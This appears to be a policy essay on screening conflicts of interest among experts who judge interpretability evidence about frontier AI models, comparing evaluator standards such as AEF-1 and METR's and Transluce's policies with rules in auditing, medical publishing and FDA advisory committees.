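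A judge of interpretability evidence who hopes to work for the developer under review is in much the same position as the credit analysts in Cornaggia and colleagues' study, because the future employer gains directly from a favourable verdict. But a credit analyst who offends one bank can apply to many others, while an interpretability researcher who wants to study the largest models has perhaps three or four obvious employers.

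But the rigour hypothesis has more support here than in credit rating. Those who recruit for a developer's interpretability team are often researchers, and they need colleagues who can find mistakes. The developer also has the model's activations, so its researchers may be best able to recognise a good criticism of their work. An evaluator who finds a missing control in a study of Claude could impress Anthropic's researchers but annoy its executives.

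In a simple model, the hope of a job favours leniency only if a lenient verdict raises the chance of an offer more than visible rigour does. But a reviewer can sometimes get part of both benefits by criticising the method severely and accepting the conclusion.

METR has twice criticised Anthropic's evidence but accepted its conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, question wording and limited answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. In its October 2026 review, METR again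 criticised Anthropic's evidence and accepted the company's conclusion.

METR gave reasons for agreeing, and readers can assess them, so neither review is good evidence that METR staff were seeking jobs. The reviews are evidence against the crude version of the leniency hypothesis, that evaluators avoid embarrassing a possible employer. They are weaker evidence about close cases, where the overall conclusion could go either way.

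Nobody has tested the two hypotheses directly on interpretability, and the field is probably too small for a good test. Suppose judges without ties to a developer reach a favourable verdict half the time, and judges hoping for a job there do so 60% of the time. By a standard formula, a study with an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would need

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

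verdicts in each group. If the rate rose from 50% to 80%, the study would still need about 36 in each. Evaluators have published nowhere near that many independent judgments of disputed interpretability findings.

Even in a larger field, it would be difficult to measure whether evaluators are lenient towards developers they hope to work for. Teams write most assessments, so outsiders can't see who argued for which conclusion, and discussions about jobs are usually private. Cornaggia and colleagues could compare two agencies' ratings of the same firm, but two outside teams rarely get access to the same model's activations. One possible test would give volunteers models with planted behaviours, like those in *AuditBench*, each labelled as coming from a particular developer. If volunteers who wanted to work at that developer missed more of the behaviours, this would be fairly direct evidence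 of leniency. However, the volunteers would have to be unaware of the purpose, and they might behave differently in an exercise with no real company's reputation at stake.

For now, Kempf's results are probably the best guide. They suggest that people who want to work for a developer may do very good work in general but be less reliable about that developer, particularly when an offer is near. If so, METR was right to treat the job talks as a conflict of interest, and a job at Google DeepMind several years ago should worry readers much less.

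### Developers as a training ground

The case for using former employees is that people mostly learn the work at AI developers. Fortune (2026) published an argument that most safety expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies that build the models. AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small, and that developers' employees are well suited to evaluating what models can do. The case is stronger for interpretability, because usually only developers' staff have worked with a frontier model's activations.

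A former employee also knows things that published research leaves out. She may know which tools a team usually runs before it chooses one to report, or which training environments tend to produce odd behaviour. AISI lacked this information about training environments in its Mythos 5 investigation. An evaluator that employed someone who used to work for the developer would know what to ask for, even if confidentiality prevented that person from supplying the answer.

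The Fortune article also argues that there is no shortage of talent, since METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio (a nonprofit that works on biological risks), cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have much of the relevant expertise. That may be true of evaluation in general, but it is less convincing for interpretability, in which an audit firm would have little experience. METR also got some of its expertise by hiring from developers. A rule against hiring their former employees would have kept out Cunningham and Benton.

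Kempf warns of a similar drawback in finance. If regulators restricted analysts' moves to banks without changing how rating agencies pay them, the quality of ratings might fall, because analysts are motivated partly by the prospect of a better job. The same could happen at AI evaluators. Some researchers may accept a nonprofit's salary for a few years partly because they can move to a developer later. If they couldn't, they might go straight to the developer.

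Anthropic asks for both expertise and independence in its evaluators, and for former employees the two can conflict. Someone who left last month knows the current models but is likely to have the closest ties. A cooling-off period or a few years away should weaken those ties, but the person's knowledge of the company's models and tools would also go out of date. General skill at spotting a false explanation lasts longer. A researcher who learned it at OpenAI could judge a finding about Claude without having shares in Anthropic or former colleagues there, provided she had also sold any OpenAI shares.

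## Rules for screening conflicts of interest

Courts, medical journals and audit firms have long had rules for handling conflicts of interest. AI evaluators are writing their own, which have to settle, for example, whether and on what terms a former OpenAI researcher may judge a finding about Claude.

### How screening works

Suppose a regulator sets up a small panel to judge whether the natural language autoencoder results on Mythos 5 support Anthropic's interpretation of them. Each candidate first fills in a conflict-of-interest declaration. Whoever designs the form has to decide which ties count, whether relatives' ties count, and how far back to go.

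Those choices can determine the result. A candidate might have consulted for Google DeepMind three years ago, have a brother at Anthropic and be talking to OpenAI about a job. If the form covers only current employment, she can truthfully leave it blank. A four-year look-back would cover the consulting, but she would have to disclose her brother's job and the talks with OpenAI only if the form had questions about relatives and future work.

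Someone then has to decide how much a candidate's declared ties matter. If she decides for herself, she relies on judgment that those ties may have biased. Her manager can be more detached but may badly need her on the project. An outside body has less at stake, but it must know the field well enough to recognize, for example, that her former mentor designed the disputed tool.

There are four usual outcomes:

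- **Disclosure.** The candidate takes part and readers learn about the tie.
- **Extra scrutiny.** She takes part, and someone without the tie checks her work.
- **Recusal.** She steps aside from this case but can judge others.
- **Exclusion.** She cannot serve on the panel at all.

Disclosure takes the panel almost no effort, but readers have to decide for themselves how far to trust the verdict. Extra scrutiny requires a second expert with the same access, which for Mythos 5 means access to the model's activations. Recusal and exclusion remove the candidate's bias, but the panel also loses her knowledge.

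### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, has three provisions on conflicts of interest. Under section 2.2, the evaluator must be able to state that the developer of the system being evaluated "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Under requirement 2.3, as Transluce summarises it, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.

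Under that general duty, evaluators answer more specific questions in a checklist that accompanies their report. The checklist covers any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

An evaluator controlled by a developer therefore fails the standard, but most other ties only have to be disclosed. Our imagined candidate could answer "No" to the employment question, since she works for none of the three companies. Whether she took part would depend on her organisation's own policy.

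The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, cites early adoption of AEF-1 by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. OpenAI told NPR in November that there were no standards for embedded evaluations, although the Forum's letter had been public for two months. The letter's conditions don't bind any developer, so OpenAI was right if it meant a standard that companies have to follow.

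### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

People involved in the Forum responded to Joe Bak-Coleman's first article on its members' funding by pointing him to AEF-1. On December 3, 2026, he published a list of what he considers loopholes in the document. He also complained that it runs to about 19 pages without engaging with existing research on conflicts of interest. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers the subject in about a page. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and about a third are self-citations.

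Bak-Coleman's clearest point is that the word "simultaneously" lets someone who left OpenAI last week, or who has a job offer from OpenAI, truthfully answer "No" to the employment question. He writes that every conflict policy he has read covers the recent past, and cites the scientific journal PNAS, which counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a manuscript.

He is right about the question, but the disclosure duty stated above it is broader. On any ordinary reading, a pending job offer from the developer is a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, so an evaluator who concealed one would breach section 2.4 even if they truthfully answered "No" on the checklist. METR did disclose its staff member's job talks. Still, people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and if the checklist had included a question about the past four years, METR would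 probably have listed Tom Cunningham's move from OpenAI in May 2026. The Forum could close most of the gap by adding past jobs, consulting and job talks to one sentence.

Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 covers control only by the developer under evaluation. The section would therefore allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. A weaker version of this conflict might arise with Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic and now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

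The AI Evaluator Forum's own letter is stricter than section 2.2. In it, the Forum states that embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, a phrase that includes competitors, or have other significant commercial business with them. The Forum doesn't specify how large a stake counts as ownership, so it is unclear whether a minority investment like Anthropic's would qualify. But the letter suggests that section 2.2 omits competitor control because of how it was drafted, and that the Forum's members don't want to allow such control.

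AEF-1 specifically addresses direct equity held by a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant. That would miss the shares that the founder in Bak-Coleman's example gave to his sister. American federal law is stricter for judges, who must step aside if a relative within the third degree, which includes siblings, nieces and uncles, has an interest that the outcome could substantially affect. AEF-1 could adopt the same list of relatives without much difficulty. Rules about friendships are harder to write because people disagree about who counts as a friend, and the field is so small that almost everyone would have several to declare.

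Bak-Coleman also objects that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The provisions on control and competitors' equity do not cover this case, because a foundation whose founder owns Anthropic shares is not a developer and usually has no equity in the evaluators it supports. The general duty to disclose might cover a very large gift, but the evaluator may not know what the donor owns. For example, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit they would not name. AEF-1 could require evaluators to ask their largest donors about such holdings and to report any refusal to answer.

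His last objection is that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. He is right, but better disclosure would not solve this, because every evaluator that wants access again has the same conflict and would give the same answer if asked about it. The AI Evaluator Forum instead proposes protection against retaliation that an evaluator can't provide for itself, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

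### METR's test and Transluce's rule

METR's policy uses the test Bak-Coleman borrowed for his comparison with oil: whether a reasonable, fully informed outsider would trust the assessment materially less. METR says it mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

Such a test covers ties nobody thought to list. The imagined candidate's brother, consulting work and job talks would all count if they troubled the outsider. American securities regulators apply a similar test to auditors, based on what a reasonable investor would conclude from all the relevant facts. They also have a long list of fixed prohibitions, and they can punish an auditor who gets the answer wrong.

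METR has to imagine for itself how a reasonable outsider would react to a tie. Its staff know their colleague and have seen her careful work, so they may find it hard to think like a stranger who hasn't. They could reduce this problem with little effort by describing the tie, without names, to a dozen people outside AI and asking how it would affect their trust. The reasonable outsider's view is not obvious, since SE Gyges and METR have already reached different conclusions about the friendships between METR's staff and developers' employees.

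Transluce's employees, board members and supervised contractors must report potential conflicts when they carry out or oversee an evaluation of a particular system. Transluce can then recuse them or subject their work to additional scrutiny. But it must recuse anyone who works for the developer under evaluation or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant.

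The policy sensibly excludes diversified funds from its definition of direct equity. If someone held $500,000 in an index fund that was 2% Anthropic, $10,000 of that would be in Anthropic, and a verdict that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1% would cost her only $100.

But the fixed minimum has some gaps:

- It applies only to the developer under evaluation. Transluce would not have to recuse someone with $5 million in Anthropic shares from a review of OpenAI, although it could choose to.
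- It covers people who work for the developer now, so someone who left last month could take part.
- "Significant" has no figure attached to it.
- The screening applies to evaluations meant to provide public accountability or trust.

That last limit could matter for interpretability because a disputed finding may begin as ordinary research. Suppose Transluce publishes a paper on a new way to read activations, and a year later a regulator relies on it to decide whether a model is misaligned. Transluce might never have screened the people who wrote the paper for ties to the model's developer.

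Evaluators also disagree about whether payment from a developer is a problem. METR refuses such payments, while Transluce's policy allows them if Transluce discloses them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Those industries generally pay their inspectors, but many limit who may choose the inspector and how much of the inspector's income may come from one client.

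All these policies focus on ties to developers, but a judge may also have ties to the evaluator that made the finding. Bak-Coleman notes that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. If a regulator asked Transluce to rule on a dispute between METR and Anthropic, Anthropic could reasonably want to know about this connection.

### Screening in OpenAI's pilot

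In OpenAI's pilot, the developer also screens its assessors. OpenAI has the right to approve the staff Transluce sends, which lets it check them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI has good reason to do some screening, because an assessor with a pending offer from Google could carry OpenAI's training methods to a competitor. But OpenAI's interests differ from the public's. It would want to reject someone who might favour Anthropic, and it has much less reason to worry about someone who hopes to work at OpenAI. Transluce's own screening has to address that second case, but its fixed minimum doesn't cover discussions about future jobs.

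A developer could also use a conflict check to keep out a critic. Transluce has promised to publish the requests for access that OpenAI declines. It could also report how many staff OpenAI rejected and on what general grounds, without naming them.

OpenAI's published protocols for the pilot also cover cooling-off periods. These can apply before an assessment, to keep recent employees from judging their old team, or afterwards, to stop the developer from hiring an assessor straight away. A short wait afterwards may do little to weaken an assessor's hope of a job. If each year of delay multiplies the job's present value by 0.8, the weight used in the earlier example of future access, a one-year wait lowers that value by 20% and a three-year wait lowers it by about 49% (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). However, few researchers would accept a three-year restriction for a six-week assignment.

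### Rules in other professions

Auditing has the most developed rules, partly because of the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in the early 2000s. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief or equivalent officer worked for that firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year. The rule prevents the firm's staff from checking the accounts of a recent colleague. A similar rule in AI would make METR wait a year before assessing Anthropic if a METR assessor became Anthropic's head of safety.

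American securities rules let a company's former employee join its audit firm without a fixed waiting period, but she may not take part in, or influence, an audit of any period in which she worked for the company. A similar rule would suit interpretability fairly well. Someone who left Anthropic before it trained Mythos 5 could judge a finding about that model once she had sold her shares, but anyone who had built the model's training environments could not, however long ago she left.

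Auditors also face limits on how much of their income can come from one client. The UK's Ethical Standard bars a firm from auditing a listed company if fees from that company would regularly exceed 10% of the firm's income. For unlisted companies, the limit is generally 15%. Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees, well above both limits. The comparison is imperfect because those employees may have given independently, while a client's fees come from one decision-maker.

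The limit would be hard for Transluce to meet. If Anthropic's employees gave about $3.5 million, as estimated earlier, Transluce could keep their gifts to 10% of revenue only by raising its total revenue to about $35 million or by accepting no more than about $830,000 from them.

Bak-Coleman cites the joint policy of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines. Under this policy, a panel member's tie to a company counts as a conflict of interest if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one in the guideline. The member can take part in the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

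| Rule | Field | What triggers it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1's employment question | AI evaluation | Evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Disclosure |
| METR's test | AI evaluation | A fully informed outsider would trust the assessment materially less | Mitigation where possible, otherwise disclosure |
| Transluce's minimum | AI evaluation | Current work for the developer, or a significant financial interest in it | Recusal |
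| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Auditing | A senior officer of the client worked on its audit for the firm within the past year | The firm cannot do the audit |
| UK fee limit | Auditing | Fees regularly above 10% of income from a listed client, or 15% from an unlisted one | The firm cannot do the audit |
| PNAS | Scientific publishing | A competing interest in the 48 months before submission | Disclosure |
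| Heart associations | Medical guidelines | A tie to a company with a product in the guideline or a competing one | No vote on the affected recommendations |

PNAS would require the imagined candidate to declare her consulting, which ended 36 months ago. Under the heart associations' approach, she could not vote on Claude if she had a current tie to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, because both companies compete with Anthropic. Transluce's fixed minimum would let her take part and vote.

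The competitor rule would also exclude many more people in AI than it does in medicine. A cardiologist with ties to one manufacturer can still vote on treatments for which that company has no product, but frontier AI developers all sell similar general-purpose models, so a tie to any of them would count in nearly every dispute. That is a reason to think carefully before copying the rule. The conflict it addresses does exist in AI, though, since someone with a large holding in OpenAI could gain from a harsh verdict on Claude.

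Another advantage of the auditing rules is that an outside regulator can enforce them against unwilling firms, whereas evaluators fill in their own checklists under AEF-1.

### The EU and UN panels

The EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models. The panel can send the office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It could therefore have to judge interpretability evidence about a particular model.

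The Act requires the experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Each expert must also complete a public declaration of interests, and the Commission must have procedures to manage and prevent conflicts. These rules go further than AEF-1 because they cover ties to a developer's competitors from the start and a public body does the screening. However, the Act doesn't specify how many years must pass before someone who has left a developer counts as independent, or whether a university laboratory with grants from developer-linked philanthropy does, so much depends on how strictly the Commission interprets "independent".

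The AI Office also has ties to evaluators. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to give the office technical assistance. If METR and a developer disagreed about a model, the office would have to weigh a finding by one of its own contractors. The panel could help if its members had no such contract.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the different task of summarising existing research for governments. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and have to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Byline Times reported on conflicts of interest on the panel in September 2026. A member with a conflict of interest has less influence on a broad summary by 40 people than on a five-person panel's vote about a single model. The UN's rules might therefore be adequate for its reports but too weak for a dispute like the one over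 Mythos 5.

### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Most of these rules rely at least partly on disclosure, on the theory that readers who know about a tie can discount a biased verdict. To discount it well, they also need to know how large the bias is.

A disclosure statement reveals a judge's tie to a developer, but it doesn't show how much the tie changes the judge's rates of reassuring verdicts, which readers need to know to adjust for it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe. A judge without ties gives a reassuring verdict on 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so a reassuring verdict should raise the reader's estimate to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. If a tie to the developer raises those rates to 90% and 40%, the same verdict should raise the estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69%. An alarming verdict from the judge with the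 tie should count for more, raising the chance that the model is unsafe to about 86% instead of 80%.

Disclosure may also change what the conflicted person says. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Estimators saw the jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate answers. Advisers could examine it closely before suggesting a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high.

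Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid when estimators guessed high suggested about $20 if the estimator did not know about the incentive, and about $24 if the estimator did. Estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, which was further from the true value.

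The researchers proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect from listeners, or they may feel that once they have disclosed a conflict, they no longer have to be impartial. Similarly, an interpretability judge who has declared a grant from a developer-linked foundation might feel free to write that the evidence "indicates" something when it only weakly suggests it.

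The experiment is clearly a limited guide to expert panels, though. The advisers played a short game with strangers, had no professional reputation to protect and did not have to explain their figures. A judge of the Mythos 5 evidence would have to publish her reasons, and other specialists would check them for mistakes.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. This is a reason to have an independent secretary announce a panel member's conflicts and to let the other members vote by secret ballot.

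Medical research suggests that readers respond unevenly to disclosures of conflicts of interest. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. The doctors discounted rigorous trials as well as weak ones. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) later ran a trial at a medical journal, covering more than 3,000 reviews, in which some peer reviewers received the authors' conflict disclosures. The disclosures had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the papers. Disclosure may therefore make readers too suspicious of good work in one setting and have no effect in another.

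The most encouraging result is that disclosure can lead people to avoid a conflict of interest when they still have the choice. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them. More advisers declined it when they knew that the people they advised would learn of their choice, and their advice became less biased. An evaluator could apply this by telling staff before an assessment starts that its report will disclose any job talks with the developer. Some staff would probably then postpone such talks until the report was out.

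## How many judges remain after screening, and ways to use conflicted experts

Suppose a regulator needs a panel to judge the interpretability evidence on Mythos 5 and excludes anyone whose employer has a financial tie to Anthropic. It could start from the 122 interpretability staff in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and remove staff one employer at a time.

### Screening by employer

Excluding Anthropic's 40 people leaves 82. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire's 29 people are excluded too, which leaves 53. Transluce sets no limit on gifts from developers' employees, but a regulator that applied the 15% limit from British auditing would exclude Transluce's 15 staff because of the gifts from Anthropic's employees, leaving 38.

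The remaining 38 people work in seven groups. Two of these groups, David Bau's laboratory and Timaeus, have had grants from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested early in Anthropic. If the regulator also excluded these two groups, which have 20 people between them, 18 people would remain. The true number may be lower, since any of the other five groups could turn out to have a similar grant.

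The panel would also want people who have worked on large models. Most of those who clearly have this experience are at Anthropic, Goodfire and Transluce, so the regulator would already have excluded them. If a third of the remaining 18 candidates had this experience, the regulator would have six people to choose from.

For a dispute about an OpenAI model, the same steps give the same numbers, but the reasons for exclusion differ. McAleese counted OpenAI's 15 safety staff under another heading, so removing them doesn't change the count of 122. Anthropic's 40 are excluded because they work for a competitor, and Goodfire's 29 because of the company's work for OpenAI.

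| Group removed | Left for an Anthropic model | Left for an OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 122 | 122 |
| The developer's own staff | 82 | 122 |
| Competitors' staff | 82 | 82 |
| Goodfire | 53 | 53 |
| Transluce | 38 | 38 |
| Groups with known Coefficient grants | 18 | 18 |

Transluce is the doubtful case in the OpenAI column. Gifts from OpenAI's employees were well within the limit and its pilot at OpenAI is unpaid, so it fails the screen only if the regulator also counts gifts from employees of a competitor of OpenAI. If Transluce stayed in, the last two figures for OpenAI would be 53 and 33.

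### Which assumptions matter most

The rule about competitors makes the largest difference. Without it, screening for a dispute about an OpenAI model would remove only Goodfire from the pool, because the known donor stakes are in Anthropic. That would leave 93 people instead of 18, although 40 of the 93 would be Anthropic employees. The rule matters less for an Anthropic model, though it would exclude Goodfire for its work with OpenAI even if Anthropic had sold its stake in the company.

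The effect of the undercount depends on where the missing people work. If the people McAleese missed equal 50 to 100% of those counted, there are another 61 to 122. If they are spread across employers like the rest, the pool would grow from 38 to between 57 and 76. If they all work at places without a disqualifying tie, it would grow to between 99 and 160, and if they all work at developers it would stay at 38. Many of them are probably academics, which makes the higher figures more likely, but some of those academics would have to learn the tools first.

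The first screening step removes all 40 people counted from Anthropic, so doubts about how many of them really do interpretability don't affect the number of judges who remain.

Counting people also overstates the number of judges. A university group usually has one professor and a larger number of students and postdoctoral researchers, and two of the other groups have only two people each. If each of the five remaining groups has one person senior enough to judge a dispute, and each of those five people has a 50% chance of being free and willing, the regulator would have only a 50% chance of filling a panel of three.

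### Screening individuals instead

For most ties, AEF-1 requires only disclosure. In the Mythos 5 dispute, it would rule out the 40 experts who work at Anthropic and leave 82. An organisation might then recuse a few more under its own policy. If one in ten of the 82 were recused because they had shares in Anthropic or a spouse who worked there, about 74 would remain, roughly four times as many as under the strictest version of the employer screen.

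Neither approach is right for every tie, so a sensible rule would screen small organisations as a whole and large ones person by person. An unrestricted gift from Anthropic's employees helps pay everyone at Transluce, so a form about personal interests will miss it. A Goodfire researcher with shares in Goodfire gains from the company's relationship with OpenAI whether or not she works on it. But a grant to one professor is little reason to doubt a colleague with separate funding, and excluding the whole university because of it would rule out people the panel needs.

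### What exclusion bought in drug regulation

No one has tested strict exclusion on interpretability panels. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 meetings that 16 of these committees held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but members stepped aside in only about 1% of their appearances. For the 76 meetings with a suitable vote on a particular drug, the researchers recounted the vote without anyone who had a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the recount did not reverse any of the results.

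Conflicted experts can still decide a vote. In 2005, at a meeting outside the study's period, a committee considered three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Experts who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for experts without conflicts. Without the conflicted experts' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

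Excluding conflicted experts can leave a panel without expertise it needs. Lurie and colleagues mention a committee that met without a cardiologist to consider whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. A panel on Mythos 5 would be in a similar position if it lost its only member who had worked with natural language autoencoders. Still, seven of the 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%. The researchers took this as a sign that the FDA could find experts without conflicts if it tried hard enough, though medicine has many more experts to choose from than interpretability does.

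*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it as members without ties, and members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone had 4.97 times the odds. If members without ties vote in favour half the time, these odds correspond to about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no detectable bias.

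These results concern individual votes, and a shift of this size changes a recommendation only when the committee is closely divided. The effect also depends on the share of members with ties, which was only about 13% at the median meeting, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

An interpretability panel could easily have a much higher share of members with ties. Suppose five members vote independently, and those without ties side with the developer 50% of the time and those with ties 60% of the time. The developer would win a majority 54% of the time with one tied member and 65% of the time with four. Lurie and colleagues' finding that exclusion changed no results is therefore less reassuring for AI than it first appears.

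Expertise may affect committee members' votes more than financial conflicts do. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a negative relation under a broader one. It found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, drove their votes. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) raises the possibility that companies mostly hire the best experts as advisers. If they do, excluding advisers also lowers the average skill of the panel.

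### Advice without a vote

The heart associations let conflicted experts join the discussion but not vote. The same compromise would let the Mythos 5 panel question the people who know the evidence best. The panel could ask Anthropic's researchers how they chose the threshold for calling a rationalisation signal "stable", and how the count would change with a different threshold.

A conflicted expert could decide the result without voting, especially if she is the only person in the room who understands the tool. Lurie and colleagues looked for a similar effect in drug committees by comparing the share of conflicted people at each meeting with how the whole committee voted, and found no relationship. That is mildly reassuring, but those committees had a median of nine members and four voting consultants, most of them able to challenge a colleague on the science. Three statisticians listening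 to Anthropic's interpretability team would find that harder. They could partly compensate by asking their questions in writing and publishing the answers, so that specialists elsewhere could object before the vote.

A panel could also make exceptions for indispensable experts. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that the FDA has waived conflicts for some committee members, and that one of its tests was whether the need for the person outweighed the potential conflict. In interpretability, nearly every candidate could claim to be indispensable, so a waiver would work better if someone other than the panel's organiser granted it, and only after a public search for a replacement.

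Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. They also recommend subcontracting and consortia where one auditor lacks the necessary expertise, though some of them work at evaluators that would probably receive this work. Someone who recently left the developer could be useful as a subcontractor with a narrow task, even while a cooling-off period kept her off the panel.

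In the Mythos 5 case, the conflicted expert could run the missing control and report how often the natural language autoencoder raises a false alarm. The panel would choose the passages and fix the scoring rule before she saw any results, and someone without ties to the developer would rerun a sample. These safeguards would leave her little room to influence the result, and the panel would get a number it badly needs. The same arrangement wouldn't work for deciding whether the signals amount to disbelief, because nobody can specify in advance a procedure for settling that.

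### Pairing experts with opposing ties

A panel could appoint one expert with a tie to Anthropic and another with a tie to OpenAI, instead of looking for two without ties, in the hope that each will catch the other's bias. Pham-Kanter's finding of no detectable bias among medical committee members with ties to both sides seems to support this. It also raises doubts about the employer screen, because the strict version removes 44 people at organisations like Goodfire and Transluce, which each have ties to both companies.

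But that evidence is weaker than it looks. The odds ratio for members with both ties was 1.16 (p = 0.48), which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8. That interval includes 1.49, the estimate for members tied only to the maker, so the study can't rule out an equally large bias among members with both ties. Transluce's gifts were also far from balanced.

A more serious difficulty is that a tie to a competitor may not bias an expert in the opposite direction. In Lurie and colleagues' data, experts with ties to a competitor were 1.2 times as likely as others to vote for the drug under review. The researchers suggested that any company tie might indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. Two interpretability researchers from rival developers could likewise both believe that these tools work, or that a frontier model which misbehaves occasionally is still acceptable. Pairing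 them would offset their loyalties to different companies but not their shared assumption. An Anthropic researcher might be better paired with someone who has published criticism of the method.

Pairing is most useful if the two experts have to write down where they disagree. On Mythos 5, they might agree that the 19% figure needs a control and on what false alarm rate would make it uninformative, but still disagree about what the model believed. The voting members would then know which part of the dispute a measurement could settle. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly urges developers to embed several evaluators and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees.

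### Developers testing each other's models

A strict screen removes the specialists employed by rival developers. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI have experience with frontier models that few of the 38 can match.

In summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI set a precedent for competitors testing each other's models when they ran their own alignment evaluations on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, which one would not expect from a company that only wanted to embarrass a competitor. But these were behavioural tests, done without access to the models' activations, which are needed to judge an interpretability dispute.

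Anthropic is unlikely to give OpenAI the weights of Mythos 5, for good security reasons. OpenAI could instead send its analysis code to Anthropic, which would run it on its own machines and return only the scores. A third party would have to confirm that Anthropic ran the code unchanged on the right model. Even then, some tools would have to be trained on the model first, and the scores might reveal something about how Anthropic built the model.

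Incentives are the other problem. A company may want to damage a competitor, but it also knows that the competitor will test its models next. If OpenAI is lenient about a doubtful Anthropic finding this year, Anthropic may be lenient in return. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because they would see two companies reaching similar conclusions and might take that for confirmation. Both companies also want to avoid a ruling that frightens regulators into restricting all frontier models.

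Rival developers would make good challengers but poor judges. If OpenAI's researchers criticize Anthropic's method, other people can check whether they are right, so the criticism is worth hearing whatever their motives. A reassuring verdict from the same researchers deserves less weight.

### Generalists who hear from specialists

A panel could also consist of experienced scientists from other fields, such as statisticians and neuroscientists, who hear specialists from both sides and then vote. It would be much easier to find such scientists without ties to AI developers, and they could spot some of the weaknesses in the Mythos 5 evidence without being interpretability researchers.

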